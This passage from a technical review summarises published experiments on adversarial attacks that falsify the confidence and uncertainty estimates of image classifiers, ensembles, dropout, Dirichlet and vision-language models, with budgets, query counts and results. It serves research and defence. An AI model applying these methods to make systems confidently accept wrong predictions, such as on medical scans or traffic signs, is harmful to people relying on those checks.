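| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 377.3 | 624.8 | 317.8 | 282 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 261.0 | 521.6 | 359.7 | 229 | 566 |
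| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 361.7 | 572.3 | 298.2 | 265 | 617 |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations from the accuracies. With a budget of 0.005, the white-box attack raised AURC to between 92% and 99% of its worst possible value on every network. Even at a tenth of that budget, all five networks ranked their predictions worse than a random order would.

These budgets are very small, perhaps too small for some real attackers. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 0.005 is about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. After halving, the average change to EfficientNetB0's images was 0.65 of a step. A budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a step, and most changes that small would disappear when the image was saved, because image files store whole steps. Galil and El-Yaniv measured some damage even at a hundredth of a step, so they must have given the networks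 unrounded pixel values. An attacker who can only upload a normal image file would probably need a larger budget. The experiments did not test the harder problem facing an attacker who can only place an object in front of a camera.

The black-box budget of 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps, or 7 on average for EfficientNetB0 after halving, so the perturbation survives rounding. At this budget, the attack made every network's ranking worse than random. It affected ResNet50 most, and at 0.005 ResNet50 was the only network whose ranking the black-box attack made worse than random, with an AURC of 436.9. All ten substitute networks were also ResNet50s, so this result applies to an attacker who has guessed the target's architecture. The results for the other four networks better indicate what an attacker can do without that knowledge.

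A larger budget did not always do more damage. Against VGG16, the black-box attack did more damage with a budget of 0.005 than with one of 0.05 when more than 60% of the predictions were accepted. One explanation Galil and El-Yaniv offer is that a single large step overshoots, because the gradient describes the network only near the original image. They suggest taking many small steps instead, as projected gradient descent does.

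ACE was weaker on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 0.005, it raised the AURC of a ResNet18 from 6.5 to 175, out of a possible 200, and that of a VGG16 from 8.5 to 133.8, out of a possible 252. At 0.0005, both networks still ranked their predictions much better than random. Image size may partly explain the weaker effect, since a CIFAR-10 image has about 3,000 pixel values, while these ImageNet networks normally take about 150,000, so a tiny change to every value adds up to much less.

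### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet, a network built for selective prediction, has one part that chooses a label and a selector that learns during training which inputs to accept. One might expect it to resist an attack on softmax confidence, because it uses the selector rather than the softmax to decide which inputs to reject.

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked two versions trained on CIFAR-10, one built on ResNet18 and one on VGG16. They tried a direct attack, which follows the gradient of the selector's score, and an indirect attack, which follows the gradient of the softmax confidence instead. Under both attacks, the selector still decided which images to accept. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the error rate at the network's normal coverage.

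| Version | Coverage | Error rate before | Direct attack, 0.005 | Indirect attack, 0.005 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 64.8% | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% | 7.98% |
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% | 8.30% |

The last column shows what the error rate would be if the selector accepted every mistake the network makes (own calculation). The indirect attack nearly reached that rate. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the ResNet18 version makes 517 mistakes. The selector normally accepts about 8 of them, but it accepted about 484 under the direct attack and about 516 under the indirect one.

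Galil and El-Yaniv speculate that the indirect attack did better because softmax confidence tracks an image's distance from the decision boundary, so an attacker can use it to control that distance directly, while the selector's score may not track it. They did not test this explanation, and the advantage is small. With a budget of 0.0005, the two attacks were level on VGG16, and the direct one was slightly ahead on ResNet18. An attacker doesn't need to know how a system measures confidence, because attacking the softmax also damages the selector. Attacking the softmax also worked against Monte Carlo dropout.

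### How much the true label is worth

ACE needs the true label of every image. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* shows how much damage remains without it. The paper generalises ACE to a family of attacks that solve

$$\max_{\gamma} \; s \cdot L(f(x+\gamma), \omega) \quad \text{with the label unchanged and } \gamma \text{ within the budget}$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of class $\omega$ falls. The attacker chooses whether $\omega$ is the true class or the predicted one, and whether to lower its probability ($s = 1$) or raise it ($s = -1$).

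Lowering the probability of the true class amounts to maximum miscalibration. Confidence falls when the prediction is correct and usually rises when it is wrong, because part of the probability taken from the true class usually goes to the predicted class. The table gives the ECE, computed with equal numbers of predictions in each bin, for a ResNet50 on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255 and a variant of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

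| Attack | Needs the true label? | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.70% | 3.06% |
| Lower the true class | Yes | 47.23% | 18.79% |
| Lower the predicted class | No | 25.17% | 11.87% |
| Raise the predicted class | No | 23.72% | 5.19% |

On ImageNet, an attacker who knows the true labels can cause roughly twice the calibration error of one who doesn't, who can still raise it to more than six times its original value. The overconfidence result can't rise much further because it is capped at the classifier's error rate, which was 24% for the ResNet50 that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked. Raising the perturbation budget to 3/255 changed these three ImageNet results by less than three percentage points.

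ECE understates the advantage of knowing the true labels, though, because an attacker needs some information about which predictions are wrong to reverse a ranking. Ledda and colleagues define their attack without reference to whether a prediction is correct, so it doesn't need true labels. They point out that uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so an attacker can only aim to break its statistical link with error.

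### Calibration attacks by random search

ACE works mainly through gradients. Obadinma and colleagues showed that an attacker can do serious damage without them, provided that the target reveals its probabilities. They define two losses, which the attacker tries to make as small as possible. If $k$ is the predicted class,

$$M_{\text{under}} = p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j, \qquad M_{\text{over}} = 1 - p_k$$

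The predicted label must stay the same. For each image, the maximum miscalibration and random confidence attacks use whichever of the two losses moves the classifier's confidence in the desired direction.

The black-box version adapts Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of an image at random positions. The search stops when the loss drops below 0.01 or after 1,000 rounds. Obadinma and colleagues removed Square Attack's usual initial perturbation because it tended to change the predicted label. They set the perturbation budget to 0.05, the same as in Galil and El-Yaniv's largest black-box test.

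They attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), both pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on smaller datasets. The results below are for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. ResNet-50 classified 88.1% of the test photographs correctly, and ViT classified 93.5% correctly.

| Attack | ResNet-50: ECE | Average confidence | Average queries | ViT: ECE | Average confidence | Average queries |
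|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | | 0.064 | 0.882 | |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 74 | 0.572 | 0.404 | 119 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 16 | 0.043 | 0.974 | 525 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 73 | 0.616 | 0.431 | 105 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 69 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 106 |

The maximum miscalibration attack multiplied ResNet-50's calibration error by almost 12, using about 73 queries per image. Charging per query or limiting the query rate would hardly slow it down.

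The same attack raised ResNet-50's ECE from 0.035 to 0.397 on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects, and from 0.019 to 0.419 on German traffic signs. Obadinma and colleagues included the traffic signs because they are relevant to self-driving cars.

Each run used 500 test images, and each result is an average over three trained copies of the network. That is plenty for measuring how far confidence falls on correct predictions, but the results for raising confidence on wrong predictions come from few images, especially for the more accurate networks. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 60 of 500 CIFAR-100 photographs and only about 14 of 500 traffic signs.

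The random confidence attack on ResNet-50 produced an oddly high ECE of 0.558. If the attack had made confidence independent of correctness, ECE would have been about 0.39. ECE cannot exceed the average gap between each prediction's confidence and its correctness, so with an overall average confidence of 0.514, wrong predictions must have averaged at least 0.80 and correct ones at most 0.48 (own derivation). The attack must therefore have partly reversed the usual ranking, giving wrong predictions more confidence on average than correct ones, even though it did not use the true labels.

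The stopping rule may be part of the reason. As printed, the algorithm ends a random attack early only if the confidence exactly equals its target or the loss is already close to zero. A random search would seldom hit the target exactly, so the confidence on many images would pass it and continue to one extreme or the other. Wrong predictions usually start with lower confidence, so a random target is more often above that starting level, and the attack more often raises the confidence.

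### Why the attack stopped short

The theoretical maximum ECE for this ResNet-50 is 0.991, but the attack reached only 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of rounds. Their test of longer attacks makes this doubtful, because ECE began to level off at around 500 rounds and had risen little further by 5,000. The more likely cause is the underconfidence loss, under which the attacker gains nothing by continuing once two classes tie.

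Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, used a loss without this problem. One term rewards the correct label and another rewards equal probabilities for all classes. In their example, a ResNet50 correctly labelled an ImageNet photograph of a Samoyed with 40.1% confidence. After a change of at most 0.03 per pixel, the label was still correct but the confidence was 2.3%, far below the level of a two-way tie.

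Their method does not guarantee that the label stays the same, because keeping it is only one term in the attack's objective. When they gave more weight to making the class probabilities equal, confidence fell further, but so did accuracy. The main comparison tables in the posted draft are also empty, so the Samoyed example shows that such low confidence is possible but not how often an attacker can achieve it.

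### Lowering confidence is cheaper than raising it

To compare raising and lowering confidence fairly, Obadinma and colleagues selected images with a confidence close to 80% or 90% and tried to change that confidence by 10% in each direction. Lowering it took fewer queries on average in all 12 comparisons, which covered two networks, three datasets and two starting confidence levels.

The gap between lowering and raising the confidence was widest for ViT on CIFAR-100. From a starting confidence of 90%, lowering it took 20 queries on average and raising it took 884. Many attempts to raise it probably failed, since 884 is close to the limit of 1,000 and the average confidence reached only 97.1%. For ResNet-50, the averages were 8.5 and 36.5. The gap was smaller from a starting confidence of 80%, where lowering and raising it took 6.5 and 9.8 queries for ResNet-50, and 8.8 and 56 for ViT. This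 fits the shape of the softmax, which flattens near 1.

The overconfidence attack on ResNet-50 is an apparent exception to this. It took only 16 queries per image on average, with a median of one, because the model was already so close to full confidence on most of the photographs that no change was needed.

Because underconfidence attacks take fewer queries than overconfidence attacks, it is easier to flood a clinic with needless referrals than to slip a mistake past its doctors. Overconfidence is still the greater danger in many settings, because the attacker may need to raise the confidence of only one wrong prediction, and several hundred queries is not many for that purpose.

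### Larger networks

Larger networks were not consistently safer. Under maximum miscalibration on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.531 for ResNet-18, 0.606 for ResNet-50 and 0.539 for ResNet-152. It was 0.616 for ViT-Base and 0.531 for ViT-Large. The base and large versions of Swin, a later kind of vision transformer, did somewhat better at about 0.46, still more than ten times their ECE before the attack.

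The number of queries tended to grow with model size, from 53 for ResNet-18 to 81 for ResNet-152, and from 105 for the smaller ViT to 122 for the larger one. These increases would make little difference to an attacker.

### The gradient version and transfer

Obadinma and colleagues also built a white-box version from projected gradient descent, with ten steps and the same budget of 0.05. On CIFAR-100 it was much weaker than the black-box random search. Its maximum miscalibration attack raised ResNet-50's ECE to 0.187, compared with 0.606 for the random search. They explain that the most powerful gradient steps tend to flip the label. To avoid this, they discarded part of each update, with a dropout factor of 0.95 when lowering confidence and 0.2 when raising it, which left mostly weak changes. On Caltech-101 the two versions did about equally well.

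The weak result reflects this particular method, so it is poor evidence about the value of full access. A white-box attacker could also run the random search, so full access can't leave them worse off. ACE did far more damage to rankings with a single gradient step, because when a step flips the label, ACE shrinks the step instead of discarding parts of it.

The researchers then tested whether an attack made for one network works on another. They built underconfidence attacks against ViT and ran ResNet-50 on the altered images.

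| Underconfidence attack | ResNet-50's ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.916 |
| Random search, made for ViT | 0.104 | 0.780 |
| Random search, made for ResNet-50 | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Gradient version, made for ViT | 0.196 | 0.729 |
| Gradient version, made for ResNet-50 | 0.213 | 0.747 |

The random search lost most of its effect, while the gradient version did almost as much damage to ResNet-50 as when it targeted that network directly. This is probably because gradients pick up image features that both networks use, while a random search finds patches that happen to work on one network.

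However, the attack in this test checked only ViT's label, so ResNet-50's label could have changed. Obadinma and colleagues report ResNet-50's calibration error and average confidence on the transferred images but not its accuracy, so some of the increase in ECE may come from new mistakes. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box results are stronger evidence of transfer, because ACE checks the target's own label before accepting a change.

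### Newer models

None of the networks in these two studies is newer than 2021. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a replication on recent models in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They attacked four publicly downloadable vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture and have 2 to 12 billion parameters: InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

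The attacker changes only the picture, by up to 8/255 per pixel, and must keep the model's entire written answer the same. Khanmohammadi and colleagues saved each altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image, ran the model on it again and rejected the picture if even one token (a word or part of a word) of the answer had changed. This removes the doubt about rounding that applies to ACE's smallest budgets.

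They measured the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a fully reversed one scores 0. They tested seven ways of reading confidence from inside a model, including the probability of the answer's tokens and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. They tested each method on three sets of questions for each of the four models, for a total of 84 combinations.

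Before the attack, the median AUROC for each model and question set was between 0.72 and 0.83. An attacker who knew which answers were correct lowered every median to 0.09 or less. AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations, and the remaining one, at 0.520, was indistinguishable from guessing.

The researchers explain the exception by comparing the range of confidence the attacker could reach for each picture. If the ranges for a correct and a wrong answer overlap, the attacker can reverse their confidence ranking. Among pairs of pictures that received the same answer, one rightly and one wrongly, the ranges overlapped in only 36% of pairs in the exceptional case, compared with 99.8% for InternVL on the same questions.

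Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who lacks true labels and instead uses the model's original confidence to guess which answers are correct. This attacker lowers high confidences and raises low ones. AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing but far less damaging than the near-total reversal achieved with true labels. They tested this attack on only two of the seven ways of measuring confidence. Even so, the result partly answers the objection that such attacks need true labels, because an attacker can use informative confidence to infer which answers are likely to be wrong.

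These results may occur because the attack keeps the chosen words but rearranges the probabilities of all the others. To test this, the researchers limited the change in the full probability distribution at each position in the answer to a KL divergence of 0.2. For one of the classifiers trained on internal activations, 62% of the reversal remained on average. Confidence read from inside a model can therefore change a lot even when its output probabilities change little.

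The attack could do severe damage to a working system. The experiments used a confidence threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered pictures. Under attack, the same threshold accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, below the 50% that accepting every answer would have given.

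The results were less uniform when the models wrote longer answers, of roughly 25 to 100 tokens. The token probabilities still ranked answers worse than guessing on all four models. The classifiers trained on internal activations failed on two models but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on the other two, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

The attack also has practical limits. Some of the altered pictures look different on close inspection. JPEG compression at quality 50 shrank the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. The attacker also needs the model's gradients, and pictures altered for one model had little effect on another. ACE's black-box attack did transfer between image classifiers, but those classifiers had all learned the same 1,000 categories from the same photographs. For these newer models, the danger is clearest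 when the attacker can download the model the target system uses.

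## Test-time experiments on ensembles, Bayesian models and unfamiliar inputs

Engineers often average the outputs of several networks to get better uncertainty estimates. An attacker must then shift all of those outputs in the same direction with a single perturbation. In experiments, this was clearly harder than attacking one network only when the perturbation was very small. With a budget of little more than one brightness step per pixel, an attacker with full access could reverse the confidence ranking of a ten-network ensemble almost as completely as that of a single network.

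### Deep ensembles

Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE, their single-step maximum miscalibration attack, against ensembles of three, five and ten ResNet50s trained on ImageNet. The confidence score was the softmax averaged over all members, and the attacker had full access to each member. AURC values are again multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns are this report's own calculations from the accuracies.

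| Networks | Accuracy | AURC before | Budget 0.00005 | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Random order | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| 3 | 77.20% | 65.3 | 74.4 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 228 | 565 |
| 5 | 77.61% | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 224 | 559 |
| 10 | 77.82% | 63.0 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 222 | 556 |

At a budget of 0.0005, the attack made the single network's ranking worse than random, while all three ensembles still ranked their predictions better than random. Most of the gain came from the first few extra networks. At a budget of 0.005, the advantage almost disappeared, with the attack reaching 92% of the worst possible AURC against the ensemble of ten networks and 95% against the single network.

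Ensembles helped most at the smaller budget, but rounding in an ordinary image file would mostly erase perturbations that small. They gave very little protection at the larger budget, which is close to the smallest that an attacker who uploads such files could use. Running ten networks also takes about ten times as much computing per prediction.

The ensemble's early advantage probably arises because each network has its own sensitive directions, which partly cancel when the attacker follows the gradient of the average. With a starting budget of 0.005, ACE's halving left an average step of 0.0022 for one network and 0.0033 for ten, which means a step of a given size flipped the ensemble's label less often.

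Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked the five-network ensemble using substitute networks. When the substitutes were other ResNet50s, AURC rose from 64 to 279 at a budget of 0.005 and to 381 at 0.05. When they were an EfficientNet, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG, AURC rose to 182 and 291 at the same budgets. A random ranking would give 224, so an attacker with the wrong architectures needed the larger budget to make the ranking worse than random.

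A single ResNet50 had done much worse against matching substitutes, with AURCs of 437 and 457. But averaging seems to add little protection when the substitutes' architecture doesn't match the target's. The single EfficientNetB0 in the earlier experiments had almost the same accuracy as this ensemble, and an attack computed on ResNet50s raised its AURC to 185 and 301, nearly the same as the ensemble's.

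Mixing architectures in the ensemble might protect it better. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of a ViT and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and tested this ensemble on images from underconfidence attacks they had built against the ViT alone.

| Attack on the averaged pair | ECE | KS error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.920 |
| Random search | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.708 |
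| Gradient version | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.637 |

They conclude that an ensemble does not fully protect against calibration attacks. However, the attacks changed some of the pair's labels. The KS error is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence, so after the gradient attack the pair's accuracy must have been between about 0.62 and 0.65, down from at least 0.90 (own derivation). After the random search it was at most 0.79. Calibration error stayed low because accuracy and confidence fell together. An attack on one member can clearly make the pair's averaged prediction wrong, but this test gives little evidence about attacks that leave the pair's label unchanged.

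### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, so it takes less compute to train than an ensemble. Galil and El-Yaniv tested it on MobileNetV2 and VGG16 with 10 or 30 passes per image. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probabilities or by the variance of the probabilities across passes.

The attacker with full access could follow either the gradient of the uncertainty estimate (the direct attack) or the gradient of ordinary softmax confidence, computed in one pass with dropout off (the indirect attack). The table gives the AURC under each attack.

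| Network, estimate and passes | Before | Direct, 0.0005 | Indirect, 0.0005 | Direct, 0.005 | Indirect, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, entropy, 30 | 94 | 323 | 343 | 588 | 623 |
| MobileNetV2, entropy, 10 | 95 | 322 | 343 | 588 | 626 |
| MobileNetV2, variance, 10 | 120 | 322 | 371 | 453 | 624 |
| VGG16, entropy, 30 | 86 | 313 | 334 | 434 | 503 |
| VGG16, entropy, 10 | 87 | 308 | 333 | 521 | 408 |
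| VGG16, variance, 10 | 112 | 297 | 362 | 415 | 566 |

The indirect attack did more damage in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was VGG16 with 10 passes at a budget of 0.00005, where the direct attack on entropy did slightly more. I would not give this one exception much weight, because VGG16's results at the larger budget also changed a lot between 10 and 30 passes, in opposite directions for the two attacks.

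The extra passes gave almost no protection against this attacker. With a budget of 0.005, MobileNetV2's AURC reached 623 with 30 dropout passes and 625 with plain softmax confidence, out of a possible 638. Variance was a worse measure of confidence than entropy even before the attack. The direct attack on variance also flipped labels more often, so ACE shrank its steps further, to an average of about 0.0015, compared with 0.0019 for the indirect attack on the same networks.

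Dropout did slightly better when the attacker had to use substitute networks. At a budget of 0.05, its AURC rose to 275 for MobileNetV2 and 261 for VGG16, compared with 318 and 298 for plain softmax confidence. The dropout rankings at that budget were about as good as a random order. Using 30 passes instead of 10 made no difference.

### Three ways to make the copies agree

ACE was designed for a single confidence score. In 2023, Ledda and colleagues built attacks for systems that measure uncertainty by comparing several predictions. They tested only attacks meant to cause overconfidence by making the predictions agree.

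Suppose the system has $S$ copies of a network, which can be ensemble members or random dropout versions. Copy $s$ outputs a list of class probabilities $f_s$, and $\bar{f}$ is the average of these lists.

- The minimum variance attack reduces the disagreement directly. It minimises $V = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \|f_s\|^2 - \|\bar{f}\|^2$, which is zero when all copies give the same output.
- The auto-target attack minimises $-\ln \bar{f}_c$, where $c$ is the most likely wrong class. Carlini and Wagner used this idea to evade the dropout detector.
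- The stabilizing attack minimises the same quantity, but $c$ is whichever class is already most likely, right or wrong.

The stabilizing attack pushes an image further into the class that the system already predicts. It has no explicit rule against changing the label, but neither it nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ledda and colleagues ran the attacks for 150 gradient steps, using 30 dropout samples at each step and 100 to measure the result.

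The stabilizing attack lowered both variance and entropy more than the other two. One can see why from the formula for $V$. If the average gives its top class a probability of $\bar{p}$, then $V$ cannot exceed $1 - \bar{p}^2$ (own derivation), so raising $\bar{p}$ to 0.99 forces $V$ below 0.02. Lowering $V$ does not force $\bar{p}$ up, however, because copies that all give two classes 0.5 each have no variance but are as uncertain as possible between those two classes. This may also partly explain why ACE did better by attacking softmax than by attacking variance, though the argument covers only the cases where ACE raises confidence.

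### Why uncertainty rises before a label flips

An attacker who also wants a wrong label has a harder task. If 30 copies of a two-class network all give the correct class a probability of 0.9, $V$ is zero. As the attack changes the image, the copies switch to the wrong class at different points because their decision boundaries differ slightly. When 15 of them have switched and give the correct class a probability of only 0.1, $V$ has risen to 0.32 (own calculation). It returns to zero only after the other 15 have switched too.

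Ledda and colleagues observed this rise and fall with the auto-target attack. If the attacker stops as soon as the label flips, the copies still disagree. They found that uncertainty fell steadily when the attacker instead kept the version of the image with the lowest uncertainty so far, even if its label was still correct.

This helps explain why Carlini and Wagner needed larger changes to fool the dropout detector. They had to push the image across the boundary and then far enough beyond it for the copies to agree again. The stabilizing attack moves the image away from the boundary from the start, so it avoids this extra change. At the largest perturbation limit, 8/255, the auto-target attack matched the stabilizing attack in some tests but not all.

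### Whether ensembles are weaker than dropout

Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks against two forms of dropout, one built in during training and one added to a trained network. The two forms of dropout behaved similarly, but the one added after training had a higher initial variance, which was harder to reduce to zero.

Ensembles did worse. They started with about the same uncertainty as networks with built-in dropout, but attacks with a budget of 8/255 cut their variance to around $10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for dropout. Ledda and colleagues called ensembles the least robust method they tested, which surprised them. This seems to contradict Galil and El-Yaniv, who found ensembles more resilient than single networks.

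The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, used an attack with one gradient step, and measured how well confidence ranked right predictions above wrong ones. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout, used 150 steps, allowed perturbations up to six times as large, and measured how far variance fell. Neither group compared all three methods under the same attack.

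Dropout's advantage may come from its randomness. An ensemble's members are fixed, so the attacker can optimise against the same networks that will later measure the uncertainty. Dropout samples new random versions of the network each time, and the attacker cannot tune the image to all of them. The difference may not matter in practice, because both variances are far below 0.02, the threshold that Ledda and colleagues cite for a dropout detector on CIFAR-10. A system using that threshold would accept the prediction in either case.

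They suggest that larger ensembles might be more robust. Galil and El-Yaniv's results support this for tiny budgets but give little reason to expect it for larger budgets.

### Distance from a class centre

Some methods, such as deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), estimate uncertainty from a single forward pass. DUQ learns a centre for each class in the network's feature space. It predicts the class whose centre is nearest to the input's features and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. An overconfidence attack therefore only has to move the features towards the nearest centre.

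DUQ makes only one prediction per image, so there is no rise in variance between predictions to hinder the auto-target attack. Moving an image close to the centre of a wrong class both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues consider DUQ less robust for this reason.

When the researchers mixed familiar and unfamiliar images, small perturbations quickly made DUQ's uncertainty much less useful, but larger budgets did not make it completely useless. They suggest that unfamiliar images start too far from any centre for the attack to bring them close. The attack may also have been too short to do more damage. It took 10 steps of 0.001, so if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, it could change a pixel by at most 2.6 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale, however large the budget (own calculation).

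### Image segmentation

A segmentation model assigns each pixel a class, for example to outline a tumour, and an uncertainty. With a budget of 2/255, Ledda and colleagues attacked a model trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Before the attack, the model was usefully uncertain along the edges of objects and where it had missed an object.

The minimum variance attack lowered the uncertainty overall but had less effect at the edges, probably because the prediction has to change abruptly there. The researchers therefore tried pushing every pixel towards the most common class in the picture, usually the background. This lowered uncertainty everywhere, including at the edges. Pushing the pixels towards a wrong class lowered it less.

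The more effective attack changes labels, because it removes objects from the outline. On a scan, it could turn an uncertain tumour outline into a confident finding of no tumour. The minimum variance attack comes closer to preserving labels, but it still left the model uncertain at the edges, where a doctor would most need the warning. The published evidence is a few example pictures, which show that the attacks can work but not how often.

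### Inputs that have no correct label

A network trained to recognise digits will label a picture of the letter A as one of the ten digits, and high uncertainty is the only warning that the label is meaningless. An attacker who lowers the uncertainty can get the system to accept an input it should have rejected. Every possible label is wrong, so preserving the original one serves little purpose, and most of these attacks allow it to change.

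Ledda and colleagues tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-10. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 photographs with 900 from CIFAR-100, which contains different classes, and perturbed the unfamiliar ones. Without an attack, ensembles and dropout rejected most of the unfamiliar photographs first. As the perturbation budget grew, both methods began to reject the familiar photographs first. The minimum variance attack was less effective than the stabilizing attack against built-in dropout.

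Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a wider range of methods. Much like the stabilizing attack, their attack repeatedly adjusts an unfamiliar picture to raise the system's confidence in its current label. They trained one set of models on handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on pictures of letters from notMNIST. They trained another set on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

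Besides ensembles and DUQ, they attacked DUE and SNGP, two methods that place a Gaussian process on top of a network. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as inputs get further from the training data. The table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that each system rejected because its confidence was below 0.9. The budget was 0.1 for letters and 0.016, about four brightness steps, for house numbers.

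| Method | Letters, before | Letters, after | House numbers, before | House numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (one-step attack) | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

No method was reliable on both datasets. DUE rejected almost no letters after the attack but still rejected 81% of house numbers. DUQ looked fairly robust at these budgets, but its rejection rate on house numbers fell to 4% when the researchers allowed four times the perturbation. The rates are also hard to compare because some methods do not output probabilities, so the researchers had to convert their outputs before applying the 0.9 threshold.

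The ensemble's small losses are misleading because it faced a single-step attack, while the other methods faced ten steps. With a larger budget, the single step raised the ensemble's rejection rate on house numbers to 76%, probably because it overshot. An attacker with that budget could have taken a smaller step. The ensemble was also a poor filter before any attack, accepting more than half of the letters.

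DUE's resistance on house numbers needs similar caution. Its rejection rate stayed near 80% even at four times the budget, which could mean that DUE is robust there or that its gradients gave the attack poor directions. Attacks weakened by poor gradients have misled researchers before. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) re-examined four papers that reported robust Bayesian networks and found errors in all of them, including code that weakened the attack by applying the softmax twice.

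### Dirichlet-based models

The Dirichlet-based models that Kopetzki and colleagues attacked provide a separate number for epistemic uncertainty. They output a positive score $\alpha_c$ for each class, which works like a count of the evidence for that class. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the scores, the probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and a small $\alpha_0$ means the model has little evidence for any class.

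This lets an attacker falsify epistemic uncertainty as well as confidence. Scores of (90, 5, 5) and (9, 0.5, 0.5) both give the first class a probability of 0.9, but the total evidence is 100 for the first and 10 for the second (own example). An attacker who could scale all the scores together would change the epistemic uncertainty without changing the label or the confidence.

Kopetzki and colleagues attacked differential entropy, a measure that is low when the evidence is strong and points to one answer. They tested four models:

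- PostNet estimates how densely the training data fill the region around an input.
- PriorNet trains on examples of unfamiliar data as well as familiar data.
- DDNet compresses an ensemble into one network.
- EvNet learns its evidence scores from the familiar data alone.

The researchers used CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images and SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, and attacked one kind at a time. They limited the L2 norm of each perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A limit of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value if the attacker spreads it evenly over a CIFAR-10 image (own calculation).

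The table shows how well the uncertainty separated the two kinds of picture, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect separation.

| Model | Before | Familiar attacked, 0.2 | Familiar attacked, 0.5 | Unfamiliar attacked, 0.2 | Unfamiliar attacked, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 47.2 | 22.4 | 40.7 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 30.0 | 17.9 | 30.7 | 19.5 |
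| DDNet | 82.8 | 59.2 | 28.9 | 57.2 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 46.5 | 34.6 |

With larger perturbation limits, the scores of PriorNet and DDNet both stopped falling at exactly 15.4, which suggests that this was the lowest possible score. It would be if 28% of the pictures counted as positives, and a random order would then score 28 (own calculation). If so, a perturbation of 0.5 had already made most of the models no better than random.

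Training on unfamiliar examples did not protect PriorNet, which had the lowest scores before and after the attacks. DDNet was the most robust at the small limit, but most of its advantage was gone at a limit of 0.5.

When Kopetzki and colleagues disguised unfamiliar rows in a table of measurements from electric motors, PostNet's score fell from 74.5 to 32.1 at a limit of 0.5 but rose to 99.4 at a limit of 4. They credit PostNet's density estimates, which work better on tables than on images. The higher score does not make PostNet safe against strong attackers. An attacker who is allowed a change of 4 can still choose a change of 0.5, so the attack made poor use of the larger limit.

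### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a range of plausible values. It starts from a prior, which describes the weights considered plausible before training, and updates that prior with the training data to get a posterior. It predicts by averaging over many networks drawn from the posterior, so it should be uncertain wherever networks that fit the data disagree.

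Nobody can compute the exact posterior of an ordinary neural network, so engineers approximate it. In variational inference, they choose a simple family of distributions and find the member closest to the posterior. One can also interpret Monte Carlo dropout as a variational method.

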